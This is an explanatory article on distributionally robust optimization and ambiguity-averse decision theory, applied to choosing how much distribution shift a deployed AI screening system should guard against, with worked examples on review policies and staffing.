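# Choosing how much deployment uncertainty an AI system should guard against

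## What an uncertainty set is and what a robust guarantee promises

Robust decision-making is a group of methods for choosing an action when nobody fully knows the conditions it will meet. The designer specifies a set of possible conditions, called the uncertainty set, and looks for an action that performs acceptably under all of them. Operations researchers, control engineers and economists developed such methods for problems like stocking a warehouse or investing a portfolio, and machine-learning researchers now apply them to models that will run on data unlike their training data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the branch that uses sets of probability distributions to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

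These methods give a conditional guarantee, and its value depends heavily on the choice of uncertainty set. The mathematics does not determine that choice, and Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, leave it to the user.

### Expected loss and the nominal distribution

Suppose an AI system screens incoming cases, some of which are unusual in ways that make its mistakes more frequent or more serious. The operator can let the system decide every case alone, send part of the work to human reviewers, or send them all of it. Loss measures how bad a result is, counting both mistakes and reviewers' time on a single scale. Full automation has an average loss of 0.01 on ordinary cases and 0.20 on unusual ones. Partial review has average losses of 0.03 and 0.09, and full human review has an average loss of 0.05 on both.

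Expected loss is the average loss, with each kind of case weighted by its probability. If a share q of cases is unusual, full automation has an expected loss of 0.01(1 − q) + 0.20q, or 0.01 + 0.19q. The same calculation gives 0.03 + 0.06q for partial review and 0.05 for full review, regardless of q.

The operator does not know q. In a test of 400 cases, 20 were unusual, so the best single estimate is 0.05. The corresponding distribution, 95% ordinary cases and 5% unusual ones, is called the nominal distribution. Under it, automation has an expected loss of 0.0195, well below the 0.033 of partial review.

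An operator who stops there follows the logic of ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, which chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the available data. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, point out that this assumes future cases will come from the same distribution as past ones. If they do not, the ranking of the three options can change.

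| Share of unusual cases (q) | Full automation | Partial review | Full human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | **0.0195** | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | **0.029** | 0.036 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.048 | **0.042** | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.086 | 0.054 | **0.05** |

*Expected loss of each option; bold marks the lowest in each row.*

Automation stays best until q reaches about 0.154, roughly three times the estimate. Partial review is best from there to one third, and full review is best above that. So the operator can tolerate a fairly large error in q, and needs to judge whether an error of that size is plausible.

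### The set, its radius and the worst case

An uncertainty set usually contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the nominal one, and that distance is called the radius. When the only unknown is a single share, q, distance is the difference in q (whole distributions need a more elaborate measure). With a nominal q of 0.05, a radius of 0.03 includes every q from 0.02 to 0.08.

The worst-case expected loss of an option is its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set. At this radius, automation's worst case is 0.0252, at q = 0.08. Partial review has a worst case of 0.0348 and full review stays at 0.05, so automation still has the lowest. At a radius of 0.15, q can go as high as 0.20, and partial review has the lowest worst case, at 0.042 compared with 0.048 for automation. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the option with the lowest worst-case expected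 loss. Economists call the equivalent rule for utility maxmin expected utility.

An older approach, which Kuhn and colleagues date to a 1973 paper by Soyster, fills the set with individual outcomes or parameter values and attaches no probabilities to them. In the screening example, suppose the set contains two outcomes, "ordinary case" and "unusual case". The worst-case loss is 0.20 for automation, 0.09 for partial review and 0.05 for full review, so full review is the robust choice however rare unusual cases are. Kuhn and colleagues cite this equal treatment of every outcome as one reason robust optimization can be too conservative in practice.

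A set containing every possible distribution over the given outcomes gives the same answer as the set of outcomes itself, because the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst outcome. In the example, that set lets q take any value from 0 to 1. A set of outcomes suits a limit that must hold every time, such as the load on a beam. When losses average out over many cases, a set of distributions is usually better because it can represent the knowledge that bad cases are rare.

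### The guarantee in its conditional form

Let U be the uncertainty set, P the distribution that the system actually meets in deployment, and B the worst-case expected loss of the chosen option over U. The guarantee then reads:

*If P is in U, the expected loss under P is at most B.*

The guarantee holds because B is the highest expected loss for any member of U. If P lies outside U, the loss may be above or below B. For automation with a radius of 0.03, B = 0.0252, and true shares q of 0.25 and 0.01 both lie outside the set. The expected loss is 0.0575 at q = 0.25, more than twice B, and 0.0119 at q = 0.01, which is below B. Neither result contradicts the guarantee, because it covers only members of U.

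Gorissen and colleagues, following a 2009 book by Ben-Tal and co-authors, assume that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the data fall inside the uncertainty set. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) also lists this basic assumption of robust optimization and adds that the constraints may or may not hold outside the set.

That division of responsibility is reasonable when a customer or regulator has fixed the set in advance. It is less reasonable when the designer picks the set, because shrinking it can never raise B and will often lower it. With a radius of zero, the operator could advertise automation with a bound of 0.0195, so a buyer learns very little from a bound quoted without its set.

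An uncertainty set has coverage if it contains the true distribution. Designers often attach a probability to this condition, and a set built from random samples can meet it with, say, 95% probability. Kuhn and colleagues state that, with at least that probability, the worst-case expected loss is then an upper limit on the true expected loss for every available decision at once. This follows directly from coverage, so the difficulty is in establishing coverage. The "true" distribution here is the one that generated the samples, so a 95% figure applies to deployment only if deployment resembles the source of the data. Kuhn and colleagues' statistical review leaves out guarantees for a model trained on one distribution and used under another.

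The confidence level attached to a radius can also depend on the set's centre, the nominal distribution. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019), which deals with investment decisions, warns that a wrong guess of that distribution may make the confidence level meaningless.

### Sampling error and distribution shift

There are two quite different reasons why the nominal distribution may be wrong about deployment, and Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, keep them apart. One is that the sample was small. The other is that the deployment environment differs from the one that produced the data. (They also set aside a third problem, contaminated data, which belongs to the separate field of robust statistics. There the damage precedes the decision, and the statistician tries to undo it.)

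Sampling error shrinks with more data. Another 400 cases from the same source could easily have included 14 or 27 unusual ones. The standard error of the estimate, which measures its typical distance from the true share, is about 0.011. With 1,600 cases, it would be about half that.

Distribution shift need not shrink as test data grows. If the operator moves the system to a site where 20% of cases are unusual, a million test cases from the old site would give a very precise estimate of the old site's share of unusual cases, which is the wrong share for the new site.

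Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, put the two side by side in one formula. They take a model from ordinary training and ask how far its expected loss in deployment can exceed the best achievable there. Their upper limit, which holds with a chosen probability, is a sum of three parts:

- a constant times the distance between the source and deployment distributions, where the constant measures how fast the loss can change as the data change;
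- the gap between the best achievable losses in the two environments;
- a statistical error that falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases.

Only the last part depends on n. Li and colleagues also construct an example in which the loss from shift grows in proportion to the distance, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on distance.

Li and colleagues note that most existing theory for DRO requires the radius to go to zero as the sample grows. That makes sense for a set meant to absorb sampling error, but more data from the old source does not justify reducing the radius of a set meant to absorb shift.

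### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Consider a model that reads a patient's age and routine blood values and predicts whether the patient has COVID-19. Let X be the inputs and Y the diagnosis. The joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X), and either factor can change.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the hospital starts to admit older patients, but a patient with a given age and blood values is as likely to be infected as before. In conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift or concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same age and blood values now go with a different probability of infection.

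Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) studied such models at a hospital in Linz, Austria, in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*. In their 2020 data, about 4.5% of cases were positive from March to October and about 30% in November and December. A change that large alters the meaning of a blood test even if the disease affects the blood exactly as before. If a blood pattern is ten times as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones, then by Bayes' rule a patient with that pattern has about a 32% chance of infection in the earlier period and about 81% in the later one. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) classes a change in the overall rate of disease separately, as label shift, but for a model that predicts Y from X, such a change normally alters the conditional relation too.

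Roland and colleagues then imitated a real deployment. They trained a model on data up to October, estimated its performance from November data, and compared that estimate with its actual performance in December. The estimate differed significantly from the actual performance, even though it came from the most recent month available.

When a model's performance drops, it can be hard to tell which part of the data distribution changed. *Prediction of SARS-CoV-2-positivity from million-scale complete blood counts using machine learning* reports that a model from Brazil's first COVID-19 wave performed worse during the second. Its authors suggest that the body may have reacted differently to a new variant, which would be conditional shift. They also mention changes in the prevalence of COVID-19 and other diseases, and laboratory tests that may have missed the new strain.

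Covariate shift is easier to see than a change in P(Y | X), because a hospital observes its patients' records at once and their outcomes only later. In an experiment described in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), researchers trained a model on intensive-care records from a hospital with roughly average demographics and evaluated it at others. One of those had younger patients and more African American patients, and another had older patients. These differences show that P(X) changed, but P(Y | X) may also have changed, since hospitals treat patients differently. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that tests for covariate shift in routine monitoring assume that P(Y | X) has not changed.

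Both shifts can happen at once, as Duan and colleagues found at a large American online retailer. The company had trained a model to predict which customers would stop buying, using data on customers from before a "buy one, get two free" promotion, and then applied it to customers who arrived afterwards. The new customers were different, and large discounts sent by email, which had been associated with a higher risk of leaving, were now associated with a lower one. The researchers measured performance by the probability that a model ranks a random leaver above a random stayer. This probability fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a model built from decision trees.

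In the screening example, a set of values of q covers only changes in the mix of cases. Suppose q stays at 0.05, but unusual cases become harder and automation now loses 0.40 on each instead of 0.20. Its expected loss rises to 0.0295, which exceeds the bound of 0.0252 for a radius of 0.03 even though q is still within its permitted range. Widening that range would raise B, but the new condition would still lie outside the set. The designer therefore has to choose both which kinds of change the set should cover and how much of each.

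## Maxmin expected utility and the set it needs

The statistician Abraham Wald gave the worst-case rule its classic form in a 1950 book. Wald considered problems in which the experimenter has no prior, meaning no probability distribution over the possible states of the world, and recommended the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. A loss is a negative utility, so minimizing the maximum loss is the same as maximizing the minimum utility. (Leonard Savage's minimax regret is a different rule, which compares each option with the best one available in each state.)

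With no restriction on q, Wald's rule leads to full human review in the screening example, whatever the test cases showed. Maxmin expected utility avoids this by taking the minimum over a restricted set of distributions. Much of the case for it comes from two thought experiments with coloured balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg published his thought experiments on ambiguity in 1961. Machina and Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013) calls them still the main motivation for research on the subject. In one, there are two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds black and red balls in unknown proportions. Correctly betting on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. People typically do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with known contents.

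No single probability assignment fits these choices. Someone who prefers to bet on black from the known urn must think black has a probability below one half in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on red, they must think the same of red, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

The other experiment uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Siniscalchi works through it with a $10 prize in a shorter survey also titled *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*.

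| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $3.33 |
| Green | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or blue | 1/3 to 1 | $3.33 |
| Green or blue | 2/3 | $6.67 |

Most people prefer betting on red to betting on green, but prefer betting on green-or-blue to betting on red-or-blue. If they assigned a probability to each colour, the first choice would require P(red) > P(green). The second would require P(red) + P(blue) < P(green) + P(blue), so P(red) < P(green). Ellsberg ran no experiments, but researchers who later did found the same pattern. Economists use his word "ambiguity" for the missing information about relative likelihoods, and "ambiguity aversion" for the preference for known chances.

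The last column of the table is consistent with both choices. It shows the minimum over a set containing every distribution that gives red a probability of one third, which is all the person knows about the urn.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain Ellsberg's pattern in this way. A person with too little information to form one prior considers a set of them and, being averse to uncertainty, values each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set. Their theorem, which appeared in a journal in 1989, identifies the preferences that fit this description. An option here is any assignment of outcomes, or of lotteries over outcomes, to the possible states. The theorem concerns a person's ranking of all such options, and it holds that the ranking satisfies five axioms if and only if there are a utility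 function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that:

*f is at least as good as g exactly when the minimum of E_P[u(f)] over P in C is at least the minimum of E_P[u(g)] over P in C.*

E_P is the average under distribution P, and "convex" means that C contains every weighted average of its members. The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, and C is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options.

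Three of the axioms are standard in decision theory. They require that the ranking cover every pair of options without cycles, that it have no sudden jumps, and that an option at least as good as another in every state rank at least as high. The two distinctive axioms, certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, concern mixtures, such as tossing a fair coin to decide which of two bets to hold.

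Expected utility theory has a stronger axiom, called independence. If someone prefers f to g, mixing both with any third option h in the same proportion must leave that preference unchanged. Ellsberg's urn shows why an ambiguity-averse person might break it. If utility equals dollars, the bet on red has a minimum expected payoff of $3.33 and the bet on green has a minimum of $0, so the person prefers red. Each bet can then be mixed with a bet on blue by tossing a coin to decide which of the two is played. The red-blue mixture wins with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, depending on the number of blue balls, so its minimum is $1.67. The green-blue mixture wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because each extra green ball replaces a blue one. Its minimum is $3.33, so the person now prefers the mixture containing green to the one containing red.

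Certainty independence forbids reversals only when h is the same in every state. If tails pays a sure $4 in place of the bet on blue, the minimum is $3.67 for the red mixture and $2 for the green one, so red stays ahead, because a sure payment cannot offset ignorance about the urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider their axiom easier to accept, because a person can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary option.

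Uncertainty aversion requires that if two options are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. The bets on green and blue each have a minimum expected payoff of $0, while the coin toss between them has a minimum of $3.33. So the axiom allows people to value a hedge. Certainty independence limits when hedging can affect how they rank options.

### How the set decides the choice

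The theorem holds in both directions, so every closed, convex set gives preferences that satisfy the five axioms. These sets include any set with one member and the set of all distributions, and with the latter the rule reduces to Wald's. A designer can therefore accept all the axioms and still not know how large the set should be.

In the screening example, let the set contain every q from 0 to an upper limit u. No option's expected loss falls as q rises, so the worst case is always at q = u, and the values of q at which the best option changes become thresholds for u. Maxmin selects automation when u is below about 0.154, partial review from there to 0.333, and full review above that. Three operators with the same test results and the same losses could all follow the axioms yet choose different systems because they set u at 0.08, 0.20 and 0.40.

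Most of the set also has no effect under this rule. Raising the lower limit from 0 to 0.15 while keeping u at 0.20 changes nothing here, and it does not matter whether the operator finds q = 0.20 quite likely or barely conceivable.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses one set of priors to define two standards, separating conclusions that follow from the set alone from those that also depend on caution. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its minimum expected utility over the set is at least as high. With u = 0.20, automation and partial review both have lower expected losses than full review for every q in the set, so the operator can reject full review on the objective standard. That standard does not rank automation against partial review, because each is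 better for some values of q in the set. The subjective standard favours partial review because its minimum expected utility is higher.

*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) discusses a further problem for an economist who infers the set from someone's choices. A representation theorem is a compact redescription of behaviour, and the set in it need not match what the person believes. The set can overstate the person's ignorance, because some people whose choices fit the theorem also behave as if they had a single probability for every event. It can also understate their ignorance, because a less cautious person with a larger set may make the same choices.

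### Rules that soften the worst case

Alpha-maxmin values an option at α times its lowest expected utility over the set plus (1 − α) times its highest, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures pessimism. Ordinary maxmin is the case α = 1. With q between 0 and 0.40, ordinary maxmin selects full review. Alpha-maxmin selects full review only if α is above about 0.83, partial review if α is between about 0.38 and 0.83, and automation if α is lower.

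Suppose α is 0.75. Expected loss is linear in q, so an option whose loss rises with q is scored by its expected loss at q = 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30, and an option whose loss falls with q is scored by its expected loss at q = 0.10. These are the worst cases over the smaller set from 0.10 to 0.30. An observer therefore cannot tell from the operator's choices whether the operator believes q is between 0.10 and 0.30 and guards fully against the worst case, or believes q is between 0 and 0.40 and guards against it less. This matters to a designer who wants to copy the operator's set into a new system that uses ordinary maxmin, because the system would select partial review with the smaller set and full review with the larger one.

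Variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, replace the sharp edge of the set with a penalty. In terms of losses, the decision maker values an option at the highest value of

*E_P[loss] − c(P)*

over all distributions P, where c(P) is large for distributions that seem implausible. Maxmin is the special case in which c is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. The extra input is the whole function c, which gives the designer far more to specify than a radius.

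Multiplier preferences, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used in macroeconomics, cut this down to a nominal distribution and one number, θ. The penalty is θ times the relative entropy of P from the nominal distribution, a measure of how hard it would be to mistake one for the other given data. For an option with expected loss a + bq and a nominal share of 0.05, the penalized worst case works out as

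*a + θ ln(0.95 + 0.05e^(b/θ)).*

At θ = 0.2, this gives 0.025 for automation, 0.033 for partial review and 0.05 for full review, so automation is best. At θ = 0.05, automation rises to 0.068 and partial review is best at 0.035. At θ = 0.01, partial review rises to 0.060 and full review is best. Changing θ therefore produces the same three outcomes as changing u. It is probably harder to judge whether 0.05 is a sensible value for θ than whether 40% of cases might be unusual.

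The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji needs two new inputs: a probability distribution μ over the candidate distributions, and a function φ that the decision maker applies to each candidate's expected utility before averaging with μ. If φ is concave, a candidate with very low expected utility gets more weight than μ alone would give it.

For example, let q be 0.05 with probability 0.8 and 0.40 with probability 0.2. With a plain average, the expected loss is 0.033 for automation and 0.037 for partial review, so automation is better. If the operator instead averages the squares of the expected losses, which corresponds to a concave φ, the square roots of those averages are 0.042 for automation, 0.038 for partial review and 0.05 for full review, so partial review is best. Unlike maxmin, the model accounts for how plausible the bad case is. But it requires a probability for that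 case, and the operator used a set because trustworthy probabilities were not available.

All of these rules can give more moderate choices than maxmin, and a designer with real information about plausibility should probably prefer one of them. None of them removes the need to judge how much protection is enough. (Brian Hill's confidence model ties that judgement to the stakes of the decision.)

### The dispute over information and updating

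Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object to the whole family of models, especially the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They argue that accepting these choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or caring about sunk costs. They also argue that there is no useful method for updating the "beliefs" in these models. They explain Ellsberg's choices as a misapplied habit. People learn to be wary of unknown odds because, in real life, whoever offers a bet may be able to manipulate them, and they carry this wariness into the laboratory, where it doesn't apply.

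The three-colour urn can illustrate all of these objections. Suppose a person prefers green-or-blue, with a minimum expected payoff of $6.67, to red-or-blue, with a minimum of $3.33. Before the person chooses, someone offers to reveal for free whether the drawn ball is blue. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, the person has to revise the set of distributions, usually by applying Bayes' rule to each one. The probability of red, which was exactly 1/3, now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of green lies between 0 and 2/3. Red has the higher minimum, so the person switches to red-or-blue.

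A person who foresees the switch knows that accepting the information means ending up with red-or-blue. At the start, they value that at $3.33 and choosing without the information at $6.67, so they would pay up to $3.33 to avoid free information.

In his 2009 reply, Siniscalchi treats this as a trade-off between commitment and information, which keeps its positive value under ambiguity. The urn example supports this view, because a person who could commit to green-or-blue in advance would lose nothing by hearing the news. The harm comes from switching afterwards. Designers of AI systems can often make this kind of commitment by fixing a decision rule before deployment, but an operator who revises the set every month and chooses again each time cannot rely on that solution.

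The charge about sunk costs arises when the person tries to keep to the plan. At the start, the person preferred green-or-blue to red-or-blue, but red to green. Once the ball is known not to be blue, these two choices are the same. Keeping both plans then means betting on green in one case and red in the other, although the cases differ only in whether a blue ball would have won a prize, which, like a sunk cost, no remaining choice can affect.

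Nehring accepts that such difficulties with choices over time are disconcerting but doubts that they are fatal. If ambiguity aversion is rational, people and modellers may have to get used to these difficulties rather than treat them as evidence against it. The logic is fair, but it gives little help to someone who must decide whether to look at new data.

Siniscalchi's survey lists several updating methods, so the objection must be that none of them does everything one would want. Suppose the person learns that the ball is not blue. Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution preserves the preference for red over green but reverses the preference for green-or-blue over red-or-blue. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that made the news most probable. Here that is the one with 60 green balls, so the person bets on green, which preserves the second preference and reverses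 the first. Once blue is ruled out, the two pairs of bets are identical, so no method that ignores what the bets would have paid on blue can preserve both preferences. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider avoid reversals by restricting the set of distributions to a form called rectangular, which leaves the designer less freedom over its shape.

Nehring avoids the problem by giving up the demand for a complete ranking. Under the unanimity standard, which is Nehring's starting point, one option is better than another only if every prior in the set agrees. Updating each prior separately then causes no reversals. The standard leaves many pairs of options unranked, and Nehring argues that it is rational to choose among them robustly, in a way that gives due consideration to each reasonable prior. One of Nehring's rules scores options under each extreme prior, from 0 for the worst option not already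 ruled out to 1 for the best, and picks the option with the highest minimum score.

In the screening example with q from 0 to 0.20, unanimity rules out full review. Automation scores 1 at q = 0 and 0 at q = 0.20, and partial review scores the reverse. Under the rule, the operator would therefore toss a coin between them, which scores one half under both priors. Maxmin would select partial review. Nehring expects this particular rule to prove too simplistic. Few operators would want to justify a coin toss to a regulator.

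Nehring's account of where the set comes from is more useful here. Even the decision maker will usually find it hard to tell by introspection where the range of reasonable priors ends. Nehring suggests treating the set as a hypothesis, working out which choices it implies, and using those choices to decide whether to adopt or revise it. The screening operator would then ask whether q could plausibly exceed 0.154 or 0.333, which is easier than naming an exact limit.

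### Distributions just outside the set

Even a carefully chosen limit may be slightly wrong, and *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) shows that a small error in the set can cause a large loss. In the paper's simplest example, a seller knows only that the median value buyers place on a good is λ. The price with the best guaranteed revenue is λ, which guarantees λ/2 because at least half of buyers will pay it.

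If λ is $100, the seller can count on an average of $50 per buyer. In the worst case within the set, half of the buyers value the good at $0 and half at exactly $100. If the second half value it at $99.99 instead, the median falls by one cent, just enough to leave the set, and revenue drops to zero because nobody buys. Ball and Kattwinkel find similar failures in published solutions to other problems. In one, a manager decides whether to adopt a project that an employee proposes, and a tiny change in the available projects raises the manager's regret from 0 to its maximum of 1.

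They call a guarantee robust if expected payoffs stay close to it, or above it, for all distributions sufficiently near the set. Two distributions are near each other if small changes in probabilities or in the values themselves turn one into the other. Some sets make every guarantee robust, whatever the decision, including sets that fix the averages of continuous functions, such as the mean of a bounded quantity, and balls in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Sets that fix a median or other quantile, or the range of possible values, lack this property. So do balls in relative entropy or total variation, which measure changes in probability but ignore how close the values are.

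Enlarging the set does not generally fix the problem, because some distributions will still lie just outside the new boundary unless the set contains all of them. The problem depends on whether every distribution near the set can be brought inside it by changing only a small part of its probability. It also requires a payoff that jumps, as a seller's revenue does when a buyer's value falls below the price. In the screening example, an error of 0.01 in the upper limit on q adds at most 0.0019 to automation's expected loss, so the guarantee weakens gradually. This result assumes that ordinary and unusual cases are two fixed types. If the system instead clears every case below some cutoff on a continuous score, a small shift in scores could move many cases across the cutoff at once, and the loss could jump as the seller's revenue does.

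## Which kinds of change a set covers

In the screening example, a single number, q, described every change the operator worried about. Most systems face changes that no single number captures.

Suppose the operator has settled on partial review and must decide how many hours of reviewers' time to pay for each day. On ten test days, the system sent reviewers 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14 hours of work. With 10 hours of staffing, 2 hours of work were left over on one day and 4 on another, so the average backlog was 0.6 hours. (An outside firm clears the backlog every evening, so the days do not affect each other.)

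Let x be the decision, here the hours of staffing, Z the uncertain quantity, here the day's work, and ℓ(x, Z) the loss. The DRO problem is then:

*Choose x to minimize the maximum of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] over all P in U.*

Researchers often describe the inner maximum as the move of an opponent called nature, who sees x and picks the worst distribution that U allows. Families of sets differ in the kinds of change nature can make to the distribution.

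### Moment conditions

A moment set contains every distribution with given averages, such as a given mean and variance. The ten test days have a mean of 7 hours and a standard deviation of 4. If the operator fixes only the mean, nature can make almost every day empty and put an enormous amount of work on a few days, which pushes the average backlog close to 7 hours. Fixing the standard deviation as well prevents this. With mean μ, standard deviation σ and staffing x, the worst average backlog has a simple form that goes back to Scarf's work on the newsvendor:

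*½ [√(σ² + (x − μ)²) − (x − μ)].*

For 10 hours of staffing, this gives 1.0. That value is reached when there are 5 hours of work on 80% of days and 15 hours on the other 20%.

That distribution looks nothing like the test data, in which no workload occurred on more than two of the ten days. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set always includes some that ample data would rule out. Knowing the moments exactly does not rule them out, and the worst case here stays at 1.0 however many days the operator observes. A moment set makes most sense when the designer has only summary statistics. Those statistics may be wrong, so Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed a version that lets the mean and spread differ from their estimates by limited amounts.

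### Divergences

A divergence set limits how much nature can change the probabilities of the observed cases. If case i has nominal probability p̂ᵢ and new probability pᵢ, the two most common measures of the change are:

- Kullback-Leibler divergence (another name for relative entropy), Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ);
- chi-squared divergence, Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²/p̂ᵢ.

Both become infinite if nature gives any probability to a case whose nominal probability is zero. When the nominal distribution is the test data, nature can therefore make the 14-hour day more common but cannot add a 20-hour day. The average backlog never exceeds 4 hours, the largest in the data, however large the radius is.

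For a chi-squared set of radius r, the worst case is the average loss plus √(r × the variance of the loss), provided that no probability would have to become negative. At r = 0.25, the average backlog rises from 0.6 to 1.24. Nature raises the probability of the 14-hour day from 0.10 to about 0.23 and that of the 12-hour day to about 0.15, and lowers the other eight to about 0.08 each. For a Kullback-Leibler set, the worst case is the minimum over θ > 0 of

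*θr + θ ln E[e^(ℓ/θ)],*

where E is the average under the nominal distribution. The last term is the penalized worst case of multiplier preferences. A radius of 0.1 gives 1.24 again, so the same radius means different things under different divergences.

Some divergences do allow new cases. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A radius of 0.1 allows 10% of the probability to move to any workload, however extreme. Kuhn and colleagues note that most papers use a restricted version that allows only observed cases. Under that restriction, the worst average backlog here is 1.0. Reversing the two distributions in the Kullback-Leibler formula also allows new cases, but then every observed case must keep some probability.

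### Wasserstein distance

A Wasserstein set covers changes to the cases themselves. The distance between two distributions is the lowest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. A radius of 0.5 hours allows the 14-hour day to grow by 5 hours, because that day has a probability of 0.1 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. This change raises the average backlog to 1.1.

For observed cases z₁, …, zₙ, a radius ε and a distance d between cases, the worst case is the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of

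*λε + (1/n) Σ max over z of [ℓ(x, z) − λ d(z, zᵢ)].*

λ acts as a penalty per unit of distance, and a case is moved only when the extra loss exceeds the penalty. An extra hour of work adds at most one hour of backlog, so at λ = 1 the extra loss never exceeds the penalty, and the worst case is 0.6 + ε. This assumes that a day's work has no upper limit.

In choosing d, the designer makes a judgement about deployment, including whether to expect a few large changes or many small ones. The definition above averages the distances moved. If the designer instead limits the root-mean-square distance to 0.5 hours, which gives long moves more weight, the worst average backlog falls to 0.87. If no day may change by more than 0.5 hours, it falls to 0.75. In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) suggest matching the choice to the flaws in the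 data: the limit on every case for bounded measurement noise, the root-mean-square limit for samples from a shifted population, and total variation for contamination by outliers.

When cases have several features, the designer must also put those features on a common scale. For a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from age and blood values, someone must decide how many years of age count as much as a given change in a blood value. A designer might also set an infinite distance between infected and uninfected patients. The set would then allow changes in patients' blood values but not in their diagnoses, so every member of the set would have the same infection rate. No radius would cover a rise from 4.5% to 30%, like the one at the hospital in Linz in 2020.

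### Mixtures of named groups

A group set contains every mixture of a few known populations. Suppose five of the test days, with 2, 4, 8, 12 and 14 hours of work, came from one site, and the other five came from another. The share of future days from each site can vary, but the distribution of days within each site stays fixed. The average loss over a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst case is the highest group average, which is 1.2 hours at the busier site. If the operator knows this site will supply at most 70% of the days, the worst case falls to 0.84 hours.

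A group set does not require a distance measure and is easy to explain to a regulator. But it requires a group label for each case, and it does not cover a third site, a change within a site, or any troublesome subgroup that nobody thought to label.

| Set | What nature may change | Worst average backlog (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Test data only | Nothing | 0.60 |
| Mean 7, standard deviation 4 | Everything else about the distribution | 1.00 |
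| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.1 | Probabilities of the ten observed workloads | 1.24 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.25 | Probabilities of the ten observed workloads | 1.24 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.5 hours | The workloads, by 0.5 hours on average | 1.10 |
| Two sites | Each site's share of days | 1.20 |

*Worst cases for 10 hours of staffing. The radii are in different units, so the order of the figures does not rank the sets by caution.*

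### Each set limits a different sensitivity

The worst-case figures in the table are fairly close, but the sets can still lead to different decisions. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain why. They measure how fast a decision's worst-case expected cost rises as the radius grows from zero, and call this rate its worst-case sensitivity. For a small radius, DRO is approximately a trade-off between the ordinary expected cost and this sensitivity. Apart from constant factors, the sensitivity is:

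- the standard deviation of the cost, for Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared sets;
- the gap between the highest and lowest cost, for restricted total variation;
- the steepest rise in cost per unit of distance moved, for the Wasserstein set that limits average distance;
- the gap between the average and the lowest cost, for a "budgeted" set, in which no case's probability may grow by more than a fixed percentage.

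The choice of set can change a staffing decision. Raising staffing from 10 to 12 hours reduces the average backlog in the test data from 0.6 to 0.2 hours, a gain of 0.4. Under the Wasserstein set with radius 0.5, the worst case falls from 1.1 to 0.7, also a gain of 0.4, because an extra hour of work can still add an hour of backlog. That set raises the operator's bound but doesn't increase the benefit of hiring. Under the chi-squared set with radius 0.25, the worst case falls from 1.24 to 0.50, a gain of 0.74, because the extra staffing also reduces the variance. If the two extra hours are worthwhile only when they cut backlog by at least 0.5 hours, the operator would add them only under the chi-squared set.

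Gotoh and colleagues give a sharper example, in which two sets shift the robust decision in opposite directions. A shop buys items at 2 each and sells them at 10, unsold items are worthless, and each unit of unmet demand costs another 4. The researchers drew 100 demand values at random, on average 90% from a population with mean demand 10 and the rest from one with mean 100. Ordering 24 units minimizes the average cost over these values. A chi-squared set with a radius of 1.7 raises the order to 44, and a budgeted set that lets probabilities grow by up to 45% lowers it to 18.

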